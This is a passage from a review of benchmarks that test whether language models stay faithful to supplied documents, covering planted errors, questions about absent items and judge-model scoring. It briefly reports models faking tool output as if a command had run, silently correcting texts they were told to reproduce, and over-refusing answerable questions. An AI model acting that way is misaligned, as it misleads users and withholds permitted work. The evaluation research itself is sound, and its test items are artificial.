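All 18 models date from September 2024 or earlier, so these scores describe systems that few people still use. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of frontier models, still uses the unanswerable and inconsistent questions but not the counterfactual ones. Luo and colleagues reran counterfactual items on five 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models followed the passage most of the time on every dataset tested except FaithEval. Luo and colleagues think FaithEval's claims are so plainly false that models resist them easily. Their prompts differed from the original ones, so their results don't show whether models have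 improved on GPT-4o's 47.5%.

A magnetic branch is also a poor stand-in for the errors in real documents, which tend to be wrong dates and mistyped numbers.

### Correcting a text that the model was asked to reproduce

In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study models that correct false details in a text they are supposed to summarise or rephrase. In their opening example, a teacher asks for a summary of a student's essay, which describes Confucius as an American philosopher of the Civil War period. The model's summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, so the teacher never sees the mistake.

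They took 1,000 Wikipedia texts and replaced names and other entities in two ways. In the "soft" method, they represented the entity as a vector, added random noise and substituted the single word with the closest vector. In the "hard" method, GPT-4o generated a substitute of the same type and similar length. They then gave the models a plain instruction, such as "Summarize the given text", with no warning about errors.

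A program searched each output for the original and the altered entity. These are the results for summaries with soft replacements:

| Model | Only the original | Only the altered version | Both | Neither | Only the original, as a share of entities mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 10.6% | 1.4% | 82.2% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 10.7% | 0.7% | 83.3% | 32% |
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 10.0% | 0.9% | 81.4% | 41% |
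| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 18.0% | 1.1% | 76.2% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 29.7% | 0.9% | 67.5% | 6% |

Li and colleagues report the first column as the rate of harmful factuality. This rate looks low because a summary leaves out most of the entities in a text. The last column, calculated from the others, covers only the entities that the summary mentions, in original or altered form. GPT-4o restored the original for about a third of these entities.

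Omission also explains much of the apparent effect of an entity's position in the text. GPT-4o restored 11.8% of the altered entities in the first quarter of a text and 1.0% of those in the last quarter, but its summaries rarely mentioned anything from the end. Among the entities they did mention, the rates were 41% and 21%. When GPT-4o rephrased the texts instead, it had to keep more of their content, and the rates among all altered entities were also much closer, at 18.0% and 13.7%.

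The models corrected far fewer of the hard replacements. Each of the eight models in the study restored the original for between 5% and 14% of mentioned entities. The soft method can only produce a single word, even when it replaces a full name, so some of its substitutes probably looked like mistakes. If so, the hard replacements better show how models treat a believable error.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models correct more, and the table broadly supports this. The cause is less clear because they did not check which facts each model knew. Llama 3.2 1B may have restored fewer names because it knew fewer of them. Their claim that reasoning models are more robust does not fit their data well, since o4-mini had the highest rate in the table.

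They also asked questions about the altered texts. With hard replacements, GPT-4.1 chose the altered entity over the original in 63.7% of two-option questions, and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 83.3%. However, the template always listed the original as option A instead of randomising the order, so a preference for the first option would look the same as a preference for the truth.

Telling GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to use only the given text roughly halved the rate at which they corrected soft replacements. Some of these corrections may therefore have occurred because it was unclear whether a summary should keep the errors.

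### Automatic substitution

Making each change by hand is slow, so some testers automate it. In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built 99,094 altered items from two older question sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Their program finds the name, date or number that answers a question and replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same type, drawn from a bank of 76,953 entities. The run took about five and a half hours on an ordinary processor.

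The program succeeded on 56.7% of the questions. It failed mostly on questions whose answer was not a recognisable name, date or number, so the dataset has few questions that ask for a cause, a description, or a yes or no.

All 200 items in a random audit passed four automatic checks, but the checks were mechanical, such as whether the new name appeared and the old one had gone, and could not detect an implausible passage. In one item, the actor David Soul is born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the Chicago White Sox become the Amritsar White Sox. The program also does not change pronouns, so "he" may now refer to a woman.

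Another published example is worse for a tester. The question asks which island group uses the rufiyaa. The answer key was changed from the Maldives to Sri Lanka, but the excerpt from the altered passage still gives the Maldives, so a model that reads the excerpt correctly would be scored as relying on memory. The audit sampled only the SQuAD half of the data, so it did not cover this item, which comes from TriviaQA.

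Ju and colleagues intend the dataset mainly for training and have not yet tested any models on it. An AI agent carried out the research and drafted the paper under human supervision. Anyone who uses the items for testing should read a sample first.

WillowTree's "canary trap", which is unrelated to the canary strings that mark test files, is a practitioner's version of the same idea. The firm had GPT-4 halve the numbers in passages from a client's data. It stored each false passage under the true one's search index entry, so that the search would still find it, and then wrote questions about the false values. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored the same and Claude 2 scored slightly lower, but all three models are long obsolete.

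Halving the numbers keeps totals consistent, but it also preserves ratios, which can be a problem. In the Mill Street report, 420 and 630 bicycles would become 210 and 315, and the increase would still be 50 per cent, so an answer about the increase would not show whether the model had read the altered page. Years need separate treatment because half of 2025 is not a plausible date for a cycle lane.

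WillowTree is too quick to treat any answer that doesn't match the false value as a sign that the model used its training memory, since the search may have found the wrong passage or the model may have misread the right one. Counting how many of the mismatched answers give the client's true number would help to tell these causes apart.

### Documents with no real facts in them

A tester can avoid conflicts between the page and the model's memory by inventing the whole document. For *RepLiQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024), paid writers produced 17,954 documents of about 1,000 words each on imaginary people, places and events. One describes a ransomware attack on the fictional Greenfield University. Other workers wrote five questions per document, 89,770 in all. They worked from an automatic summary rather than the document itself, which is partly why about 20% of the questions have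 no answer in the text.

Greenfield University is fictional, so a model is very unlikely to have learned a correct answer about it in training. When Monteiro and colleagues withheld the documents, the models did poorly on RepLiQA but almost as well as before on TriviaQA, whose questions are about real facts. This is good evidence that TriviaQA scores are a poor measure of whether a model reads the documents.

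All the models Monteiro and colleagues tested also scored lower on RepLiQA than on TriviaQA when given the documents. They take this as a sign that models rely on memory, but the two datasets have different documents and questions, and RepLiQA's may simply be harder. Tighidet and colleagues raise the same objection to another benchmark, CofCa.

The models in the RepLiQA study are old. Monteiro and colleagues also scheduled the last of the five batches of documents for release in June 2025, so any model trained since then may have seen all of them.

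An invented document cannot show what a model does when the page contradicts what it learned in training. Tighidet and colleagues have some evidence that such contradictions add difficulty. As they replaced more of the names and numbers in each excerpt, accuracy fell until about half were fictitious, then partly recovered as they replaced the rest, which suggests that a mixture of real and false details is harder for a model than a consistent fiction.

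*Encode Once, Answer Many* also describes a compromise in which the tester makes two copies of a document, gives one detail a different invented value in each, and asks the same question about both. In the Mill Street report, the August count might be 630 in one copy and 655 in the other. A model that gets both right must have used the page, and the test works even for facts that no model could know beforehand.

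### Repeating, correcting or pointing out the error

People disagree about what a model should do with an error in its source. Li and colleagues consider a user who needs the text as it stands, such as a lawyer examining a document or a teacher reading an essay. Silently correcting the error would be unfaithful to the text and might destroy the evidence that user needs. Luo and colleagues consider a user who doesn't know that the document they supply contains an error. If that user is writing a health leaflet, a model that repeats the error without flagging it may help mislead the public.

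A model usually can't tell which kind of user it has. The answer "The report gives 2019, but the race started in Copenhagen in 2022" serves both, because it reports the text accurately and warns the reader. But it breaks a strict instruction to use only the document, and it won't fit in a spreadsheet cell. Encouraging models to look for problems can also lower their accuracy. When Ming and colleagues told models to reply "conflict" if a passage was inconsistent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on ordinary passages fell from 90% to 85%.

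Current models don't often give this kind of answer unprompted. In Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice test, about a third of responses flagged the conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models noted it considerably more often in their reasoning than in the answer, where a user would see it. In a second test, which paired the false document with a realistic writing task, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about 25% of the most plausible ones, which a user is least likely to catch.

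Most benchmarks give no particular credit for reporting the text and noting the discrepancy:

| Test | Treatment of an answer that gives the page's version and notes the real one |
| --- | --- |
| Ming and colleagues, counterfactual | Correct, but worth no more than silent repetition |
| Ming and colleagues, inconsistent | Credit for "conflict", but only when two supplied passages disagree |
| Li and colleagues | A separate category for outputs that contain both versions |
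| Ju and colleagues | Two reference answers, with no rule for an answer that gives both |
| Luo and colleagues | Credit for flagging the conflict and for making clear what comes from the document |

Luo and colleagues come closest, though even they don't treat this answer as ideal. In the multiple-choice test, they count a model as failing to resolve the conflict if it flags the conflict but still chooses the document's answer. They also describe a 2024 benchmark by Wang and colleagues that rewards the right content, which is locating the conflict and giving both answers, but only after the model has been told to look for a conflict.

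Li and colleagues' category is too broad for a tester to give credit to every answer in it. It includes "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro, is the highest mountain in the world", which is a correction, but also outputs that muddle the two names. To reward the third response, a tester therefore has to record which version each answer attributes to the document and whether it points out the discrepancy. Recording the same things for the unaltered document will show whether the model also raises doubts about correct details.

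## Asking about illustrations, tables and references that are not there

A question about an absent item is easier to judge than one about a changed fact. When a model gets a changed fact wrong, the tester has to work out whether the answer came from training memory, a failed search or a misreading. The Mill Street report has three illustrations, so a model that gives a value from Figure 7 has made the value up. The tester doesn't need to know what the model learned in training or check the value against anything.

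This holds only if the item is missing from everything the model can read. Four situations are worth separating, because a specific answer can occasionally be legitimate in each:

| What is missing | Question about Mill Street | When a specific answer might be legitimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An entity, from the whole collection | How many bicycles a day use the lane on Harbour Road? | The collection has the same street under another name |
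| A field, from one document | How many residents answered the survey? | Another document in the collection gives the number |
| An illustration or table that the text mentions | What delay does Figure 4 show at 8 a.m.? | The text itself reports that value |
| A file that the user claims to have attached | What does the attached budget set aside for road signs? | The user pasted the budget into an earlier message |

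Questions about a missing entity are the easiest to score, as long as the tester invented the entity. If the question is about a real city that the documents don't mention, the model may answer correctly from its training data. If it was told to answer only from the documents, that answer is a grounding failure but not a fabrication.

### Documents generated from a database

The largest test of missing entities and fields is in Roig's *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026). Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses. In the method, called RIKER, a program generates documents by filling in templates from a database of invented entities and facts, without using a language model. Because the contents of each document are known exactly, the program can also score answers without a judge model. It can generate a new collection whenever the old one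 might have leaked into training data.

The questions have twelve levels. L01 to L04 cover details from a single document, and L05 to L10 require counts, sums and comparisons across several. The last two levels are questions about absent items. L11 questions are about an entity that appears nowhere in the collection, and L12 questions are about an optional field that a particular document lacks. The fabrication rate is the error rate on L11 and L12 together. Roig doesn't report the two levels separately, so the results don't show whether a missing field is harder to notice than a missing entity.

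Roig tested 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on collections of about 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words). Roig also tested 26 of them at 128,000 tokens and 11 at 200,000. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperature settings, and the whole study used 172 billion tokens.

At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate, 1.19%. Most of the other strong models had rates of 5% to 7%, and the median model's rate was about 25%. Model size predicted the rate poorly. Llama 3.1 fabricated 40.0% of the time with 8 billion parameters, 49.5% with 70 billion and 26.5% with 405 billion.

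These are best-case rates, because Roig took each model's lowest result across all temperatures and types of hardware. At the setting that gave GLM 4.5 its best overall accuracy, its fabrication rate was 1.88%. The published percentages fit a set of 126 absent-item questions, each asked eight times. If that is right, 1.19% is 12 answers out of 1,008 and 1.88% is 19. With counts this small, picking the lowest of several results noticeably reduces the reported rate, and someone installing the model wouldn't know the best setting in advance.

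Roig tested no closed models, so the study gives no rates for GPT, Claude or Gemini. The open models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Documents made from templates are more regular than real ones, which could make a missing field easier to spot. Roig acknowledges that nobody has replicated the findings with a different method.

### The effect of document length

Fabrication generally became more common as the collection grew, but by very different amounts. The table gives the best-case rates for six of the models:

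| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Qwen3 4B 2507 | 25.30% | 29.79% | 26.02% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |

All 11 models that ran at 200,000 tokens fabricated more often at that length than at 32,000. The median increase was about 10 percentage points, with a range from under 1 point to over 62. All 11 exceeded 10% at 200,000 tokens, but they did not include five of the seven models that had stayed below 10% at 32,000.

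The change from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens was less consistent, with the rate rising for 19 models and falling for seven. Three of the seven also became much worse at finding details that were in the documents. A model that fails to answer most questions will also invent fewer answers, so their lower rates probably don't mean they had become more careful.

Roig calls context length the strongest driver of increased fabrication. But the longer collections also contained more documents, and so presumably more entities that a model could confuse with the missing one. To separate these explanations, a tester could pad the Mill Street report with unrelated text in one version and with bicycle-lane reports from other towns in another. If only the second version raised the fabrication rate, the cause would be similar documents rather than length.

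A model that does well on short documents can do badly on long ones. GLM 4.6 was among the seven best models at 32,000 tokens but the worst of those tested at 200,000. A tester should therefore use documents as long as the ones the real system will receive.

### Temperature

Temperature controls how much a model's choice of words varies from one run to the next. The model gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the temperature T determines how the scores become probabilities:

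pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A lower temperature (T) favours the highest-scoring token more strongly. If that token is 4 times as likely as the runner-up at T = 1, it is 32 times as likely at T = 0.4, because 4^(1/0.4) = 32. At T = 0, by convention, the model always takes the highest-scoring token. People often recommend this setting for factual work.

Roig argues that setting the temperature to zero, as recommended, can backfire. Across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, the fabrication rate was lowest at a temperature above zero in 48 cases and at zero in 42. But Roig tested three temperatures above zero (0.4, 0.7 and 1.0), so if temperature made no difference, zero would come out best in about a quarter of the cases, which is 22 or 23 rather than 42. The count is therefore weak support for the claim that zero increases fabrication. It also doesn't show which temperature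 is best, because Roig doesn't report how the 48 cases divide among the three higher ones.

Repetition is a better reason to avoid a temperature of zero. At T = 0 a model always chooses the most likely token, so once it starts repeating itself, it can get stuck. With 200,000 tokens of documents, GLM 4.7 ran on until it hit the output limit in 2.59% of responses at T = 0 and 0.05% at T = 1. For Llama 3.1 8B with 128,000 tokens, the rates were 14.05% and 2.05%. Roig suggests that 0.4 or 0.7 is often the best compromise between accuracy, fabrication and endless responses. Testers should count endless responses separately, because they are neither inventions nor refusals.

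The type of hardware made little difference, with one exception. At 32,000 tokens and a temperature of zero, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 14.38% of the time on AMD chips and 6.35% on Nvidia chips. Roig suspects that the AMD machines were running an older version of the software that serves the model. If so, the software version alone more than doubled the rate, which is a good reason for testers to record it.

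### Finding facts and resisting invention

A model can be good at finding details in a document and bad at noticing that a detail is missing. In Roig's test, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B did about equally well on questions about details in a single document, answering 91.47% and 90.18% correctly. But GLM 4.5 Air fabricated answers to 3.37% of the questions about absent items and Llama 3.1 70B to 49.50%, a difference that answerable questions alone would not have shown.

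Across the 35 models at 32,000 tokens, the correlation between accuracy on single-document questions and the fabrication rate is about −0.7, so models that find more facts generally invent less. Roig therefore overstates the case in concluding that finding facts and avoiding fabrication are only weakly correlated. Roig does seem right that they are distinct abilities, because there are too many exceptions to predict one score from the other. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, found 96.73% of the details and still fabricated 28.08% of the time.

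Roig suggests that the developers of the GLM and MiniMax models trained them specifically to resist fabrication. This could explain why those families did well, but the study did not examine the models' training.

### Missing evidence in retrieved passages

Two later benchmarks support Joren and colleagues' finding that models often answer when the retrieved passages are insufficient. *GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) has 2,366 questions and over 35,000 retrieved passages, each annotated for relevance. When none of the passages was relevant, even the best model declined only 31% of the time.

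Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, found similar behaviour with questions from the logs of working RAG systems in China. They tested 13 models on 227 cases in which the passages were related to the question but insufficient to answer it. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, declining to answer in 42.7% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined in 33.6%, GPT-4.1 in 10.1% and Qwen3-30B-Instruct in 6.6%. Only 12 cases occurred naturally. Miao and colleagues constructed the other 215 because such gaps were rare in the logs, so the rates don't indicate how often users would encounter the problem.

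Miao and colleagues describe Qwen3-30B-Instruct as hallucinating in the other 93.4% of cases, but their scoring doesn't establish this. The judge model marked any attempt to answer as a failure, even a correct answer drawn from training memory, such as naming Paris as the capital of France when the passage mentions only that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, France. The 93.4% is therefore an upper limit on the fabrication rate, which could be much lower.

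These models still look worse than the ones in Roig's study, where the median model handled about 75% of absent-item questions correctly. The two studies used different models, languages and scoring, but the questions probably also differ in difficulty. A question about Harbour Road contains a name that appears nowhere in the documents. A question about how many people were in the Mill Street survey leads the model to a passage about that survey, and the model has to notice that the number is missing. If this explains the difference, a tester who asks only about invented names will overestimate how safe a system is.

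### Missing findings and missing papers

One can ask plausible questions about many things that a particular scientific paper lacks. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) contains 6,211 questions about 494 papers, written with the help of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some have a false premise, such as asking about the placebo group in a study that had none. Imran and Solanky tested eight models on a sample of 100 questions, and scores on the false-premise ones ranged from 0.478 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.870 for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1.

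All these scores are multiples of 1/23, so the sample probably contained only 23 such questions. In that case GPT-5.4, which scored 0.783, was two questions behind the leaders, and the ranking of the better models means little.

The score is also a weak measure of invention. A response passes if the model refuses to answer, or if every passage it quotes is in the paper. A model could treat the placebo group as real, make up its results and still pass by quoting a genuine sentence about the participants. An earlier version of the score accepted only quotations from a prepared list. When Imran and Solanky replaced that version, the scores rose by about 65 percentage points, although the models' behaviour had not changed. For a question about an absent item, checking whether the answer describes that item is more informative.

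Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, asked their assistant, Munin, about whole papers that do not exist. Munin searches and reads a research group's own collection of papers, about 68,500 in their installation. Its safeguards include a rule that its reading tool must quote a supporting sentence or report that it found nothing. The results therefore apply to the whole system, and the model alone might do much worse.

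The test had 100 items, each about a nonexistent paper. For 80 of them, the researchers supplied a DOI, an identifier that publishers register for a paper, and confirmed in Crossref that it was unregistered. They described the other 20 papers by title and claim. Munin could search the web, so it had to look for each paper and conclude that it didn't exist. It correctly refused 98 times with the model Qwen3.6, all 100 times with Qwen3.8 and at least 72 times with gpt-oss-20b. In 20 of the remaining cases, gpt-oss-20b ran several searches and stopped without writing an answer.

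Fischer and colleagues report no fabricated local citations in the 300 responses, but they counted only DOIs that belong to real papers in the collection. If Munin had described the findings of a nonexistent paper without citing a paper from the collection, the count would still have been zero. The automatic scorer did label six responses as possible inventions.

Their other test is a better example for anyone who runs a RAG system. They asked 50 questions that each depend on a single paper, once with the full collection and once with the source papers removed, so each question served as its own control.

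| | Qwen3.6 | Qwen3.8 | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declined with the paper present | 30% | 42% | 34% |
| Declined with the paper removed | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Correct with the paper present | 32 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Of those, declined after removal | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| Of those, still correct after removal | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Of those, wrong after removal | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Of those, not classified | 0 | 0 | 2 |

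Munin usually declined to answer when the paper containing the evidence was removed. Across all three models and all 150 questions with the paper removed, it gave only eight wrong answers. The few correct answers may have come from related papers or from training memory. But Munin also declined 30% to 42% of the questions when the paper was available, so some of its refusals after removal were over-refusals that happened to be right.

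Removing a paper completely is difficult. Fischer and colleagues had to turn off web access because Munin could otherwise have found the paper online. They also had to delete 2,247 separately stored passages. At one point they added a new index of passages that left the removed papers accessible until somebody noticed. Before every run they now confirm that the full collection contains all 49 source papers and the reduced one contains none.

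### Missing values and missing charts

Figure 2 in the Mill Street report is a bar chart of bicycle counts in February and August. Asking for the May count is like asking for a missing field, because the chart doesn't show it. *CHARTHAL* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses 344 questions of this kind about charts from scientific papers. Its other questions contradict the chart, are unrelated to it or can be answered from it. The model o4-mini drafted the questions and people corrected them. GPT-4o then judged whether each response contained a hallucination.

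The table gives the percentage of responses without a hallucination:

| Model | Missing information | Question contradicts the chart | Ordinary question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.77% | 19.05% | 50.63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.62% | 49.52% | 58.58% |
| GPT-4o | 36.92% | 6.67% | 53.97% |
| GPT-5 | 30.81% | 16.67% | 67.78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.99% | 9.05% | 79.92% |
| o4-mini | 12.21% | 1.90% | 67.36% |

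GPT-5-mini did best of all on ordinary questions but, among these six, close to worst on missing information. Qwen2.5-VL-72B showed nearly the opposite pattern. This fits Roig's finding that a model can be good at reading a source and bad at noticing what the source lacks, although some of the Qwen model's failures on ordinary questions could be over-refusals. Setting GPT-5 to reason for longer did not help, and its score on missing information slipped to 29.07%.

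Most of the models did even worse when the question contradicted the chart, as in "Why did the bicycle count fall between February and August?" Such questions require the model to reject part of the question as well as detect missing information. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. Current models may well show the same difference between the columns, but that needs a new test.

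Charts also make it harder to decide what counts as a fabrication. If a line connects points for April and June, a model that gives a value for May is estimating, and many users would accept the estimate if the model labelled it as one. A tester can avoid disputes about scoring by asking for something that can't be estimated from the chart, such as the number of pedestrians when the chart has no data on them.

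A missing chart is a different problem because the model has only a sentence that mentions the chart, so it can't look at the chart and see that the value is absent. The Mill Street test already has one copy of the report that mentions Figure 4 and one that doesn't. If a model makes up a value only for the first copy, the mention probably misled it. A third copy that includes the chart would show whether the model can read the 8 a.m. delay from it. A model that fails on all three copies may be bad at reading charts. The same three-copy test works for a missing table.

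### Missing files

Users sometimes forget to attach a file, or an upload fails without warning. Anthropic tests how a model responds in such cases before releasing it, and publishes the results in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts with missing context. Some refer to an absent attachment, and others contain an unfilled placeholder, as in "Summarise this report: [paste text here]".

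Claude Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing material in 93.8% of the 500 prompts, compared with 80.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best earlier model. The number of failures fell from 96 to 31. Claude Opus 4.7 later scored 91.8%, or 41 failures. The ten-prompt difference between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could easily be chance, so these results don't establish that Opus 4.7 is worse. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and the older models' scores shouldn't be used to judge them.

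These prompts also need a control in which the file is attached, because a model that always answered that no file was attached would otherwise score 100%.

Anthropic uses the name "input hallucination" both for this failure and for one of the behaviours it tracks in a separate automated audit, alongside others such as flattery and evasiveness. The audit's score is not a percentage of these 500 prompts, so anyone comparing system cards should check which measurement a number comes from.

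Another 500 prompts require a tool the model doesn't have, such as one for reading a file from a disk or querying a database. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided making things up in only 26.0% of these, compared with 84.8% for Mythos Preview and 89.5% for Opus 4.7. The earlier models often wrote a fake command followed by a fake result, as if the tool had run. In a document test, that fake result could look exactly like text from the source. If a system reads its files through tools, the tester should check the log to confirm that the tool opened the file.

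## Scoring the answers and calculating error rates

The tester scores the answers against a key listing what each document contained. Scoring usually starts with a text search for the planted item, because a search is easy and gives the same result no matter who runs it.

### Searching for the planted item

For the false injury statistic in the Mill Street report, the obvious search terms are "37.4", "Tarnbeck" and "Ilvesmoor". These miss answers that reword the item:

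| Change | Wording in the answer |
| --- | --- |
| Rounding | "about 37%", "nearly 40 per cent" |
| Words instead of digits | "more than a third" |
| The remainder instead of the reduction | "injuries fall to 62.6 per cent of their earlier level" |
| Shortened reference | "Tarnbeck et al.", "a 2020 study" |
| Paraphrase without the number | "research links this design to far fewer injuries" |

Units cause the same problem. A planted delay of 90 seconds could come back as a minute and a half.

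A program can handle most rounding by extracting every number in the answer and comparing it with the planted value after rounding both to the nearest whole number. If it rounds to the nearest ten, it will also match the 40-second delay to drivers, so it should check that the number is a percentage. To catch phrases like "more than a third", the program needs a list of wordings to search for. The tester should write that list before reading any answers and search the whole response, since a planted citation may appear only in the bibliography. If a new wording turns up later, the tester should add it and search all the answers again, including the controls, because searching one version more broadly than the other would bias the comparison.

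### Asserted, attributed or flagged

A hit shows that the planted item reappeared, but not how the model presented it. That takes a second step:

| Class | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Asserted | Lanes of this design cut injuries to cyclists by 37.4 per cent. |
| Attributed | According to the council's report, lanes of this design cut injuries by 37.4 per cent. |
| Flagged | The report gives a reduction of 37.4 per cent, but I can't confirm that the study it cites exists. |

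The instruction given to the model determines whether each class counts as a pass or a failure, so the results should list the classes separately.

Some answers fall between the classes. "Lanes of this design cut injuries by 37.4 per cent (Tarnbeck and Ilvesmoor, 2020)" credits a paper that does not exist and omits the council's report, where the model found the number. This answer probably belongs with the assertions, because a reader would assume that the model had consulted the paper. A long answer might state the number as fact in its summary and question it in a note at the end. The tester can record both or classify the answer by its worst sentence, as long as the same rule applies to every model.

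A flag must also refer to the planted item. If a model ends every answer with "please verify these numbers," that warning isn't evidence that it detected the planted item. Scorers can identify this habit by checking for the same warning in the control answers.

### Subtracting the control

Suppose a tester has 200 documents, each in a planted and a control version. The item appears in 62 answers about the planted versions (31%) and in 4 about the controls (2%). In those 4, the model presumably guessed a similar number. Planting the item raised the rate by 29 percentage points, but the tester can't tell from this difference which of the 62 answers were guesses.

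The margin of error depends on the documents whose two versions gave different results. If n is the number of documents, b is the number with a hit only in the planted version and c is the number with a hit only in the control, then:

net uptake = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If three of the four documents with a control hit also had a planted hit, b is 59 and c is 1. The standard error is then about 3.3 points, and the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors each way) runs from about 23 to 35 points. The tester can repeat the calculation separately for assertions, attributions and flags.

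### Where a search is not enough

When a question asks about an item that isn't in the document, the tester can't search the answer for a fabricated detail, because they don't know what the model will invent. Searching for refusals is also unreliable, because an answer can contain both a refusal and an invention, as in "The report does not include Figure 4, but the delay at 8 a.m. was about 40 seconds". A search also misses numbers moved from one claim in the document to another, such as "cycling rose by 58 per cent". Roig could score answers without a judge model because a database held the correct ones, but most testers need a judge model or a person to score at least some answers.

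A judge model does better with a narrow question, such as "Does this answer give a value for the delay at 8 a.m.?", than with "Is this answer grounded?", and the key makes it possible to write narrow questions. A person should then label a random sample of the answers, including some that the judge passed, because checking only flagged answers would reveal the judge's false alarms but none of the fabrications it missed.

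### Judging every claim: FACTS Grounding

Without planted items, the scorer has to check every claim in an answer against the document. The best-known benchmark of this kind comes from Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*. It has 1,719 examples, 860 public and 859 private, all written by people. The documents average 2,500 tokens and can be as long as 32,000. Scoring works as follows:

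1. The model receives a document, a request and an instruction to use only the document.
2. Judge models decide whether the response addresses the request. If someone asks for the main reasons that revenue fell, "the company faced challenges" is grounded but useless, and counts as a failure.
3. The judge models separately decide whether the response is grounded. A single unsupported claim makes the whole response fail.
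4. Each judge's score is the percentage of responses that pass, and the final score is the average across judges.

The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A response failed the check in step 2 only if all three rejected it. Jacovi and colleagues used several judges because models rated their own outputs an average of 3.23% higher than those of other models.

The rule in step 3 makes the score hard to interpret as an error rate. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, an answer with 30 claims passes 74% of the time (0.99³⁰) and one with 60 claims passes 55% of the time. A longer answer can therefore score worse even if its error rate per claim is the same.

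The benchmark also doesn't distinguish facts the model read in the document from facts it remembered from training, because a remembered fact passes if the document happens to contain it. Since people wrote the requests so that the documents could answer them, a good score is little evidence of how a model handles questions about items missing from the document.

### Version 2 and its judges

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the judges' instructions. This second version uses the same documents and requests as the first, although Google DeepMind's announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), calls it "an extended benchmark". Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions, holds the private examples and runs the models.

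Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published precision and recall imply that 252 of the responses were grounded and 68 were not, which makes it possible to work out each judge's two error rates:

| Judge | Instructions | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | version 1 | 85% | 1% |
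| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | version 1 | 72% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | version 1 | 71% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | version 2 | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | version 2 | 32% | 27% |

The new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, miss far fewer ungrounded responses than Gemini 1.5 Pro or GPT-4o did, but they still miss many, and they fail more of the grounded ones. Overall accuracy was 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for GPT-5. A judge that passed every response would have been right 79% of the time, so accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge when most responses are grounded. Cheng and colleagues instead used macro-F1, which gives the grounded and ungrounded groups equal weight.

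These are the main scores on version 2:

| Model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

The score for GPT-5.2, which led in March 2026, comes from The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that reports leaderboard results. The other scores are from December 2025, so the whole table predates the current models. The leader on version 1 scored 83.6%, but more lenient judges graded that version, so the lower scores on version 2 don't show that models have become worse.

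If the judges' error rates carried over to the leaderboard, a model whose responses were all grounded would score only about 78%, so GPT-5.2, at 76.2%, would have almost no room to improve. A model whose responses were all ungrounded would score about 42%. OpenAI's o3 scored lower than that, so the error rates probably vary between models, although failures to address the request could also have lowered its score. In either case, GPT-5.2's score doesn't mean that 23.8% of its responses contained an unsupported claim.

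Claude no longer has a judge from its own family, while the Gemini and GPT models do. The self-preference in version 1 was about 3%. That is too small to explain Claude Opus 4.5's 12-point gap to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it could easily change the order of models a point or two apart.

### A high score with no document

A grounding score can be high even when the model has no document. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini answer 250 biomedical questions with passages from five search methods, and once with no passages. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with DeepEval, a widely used evaluation tool.

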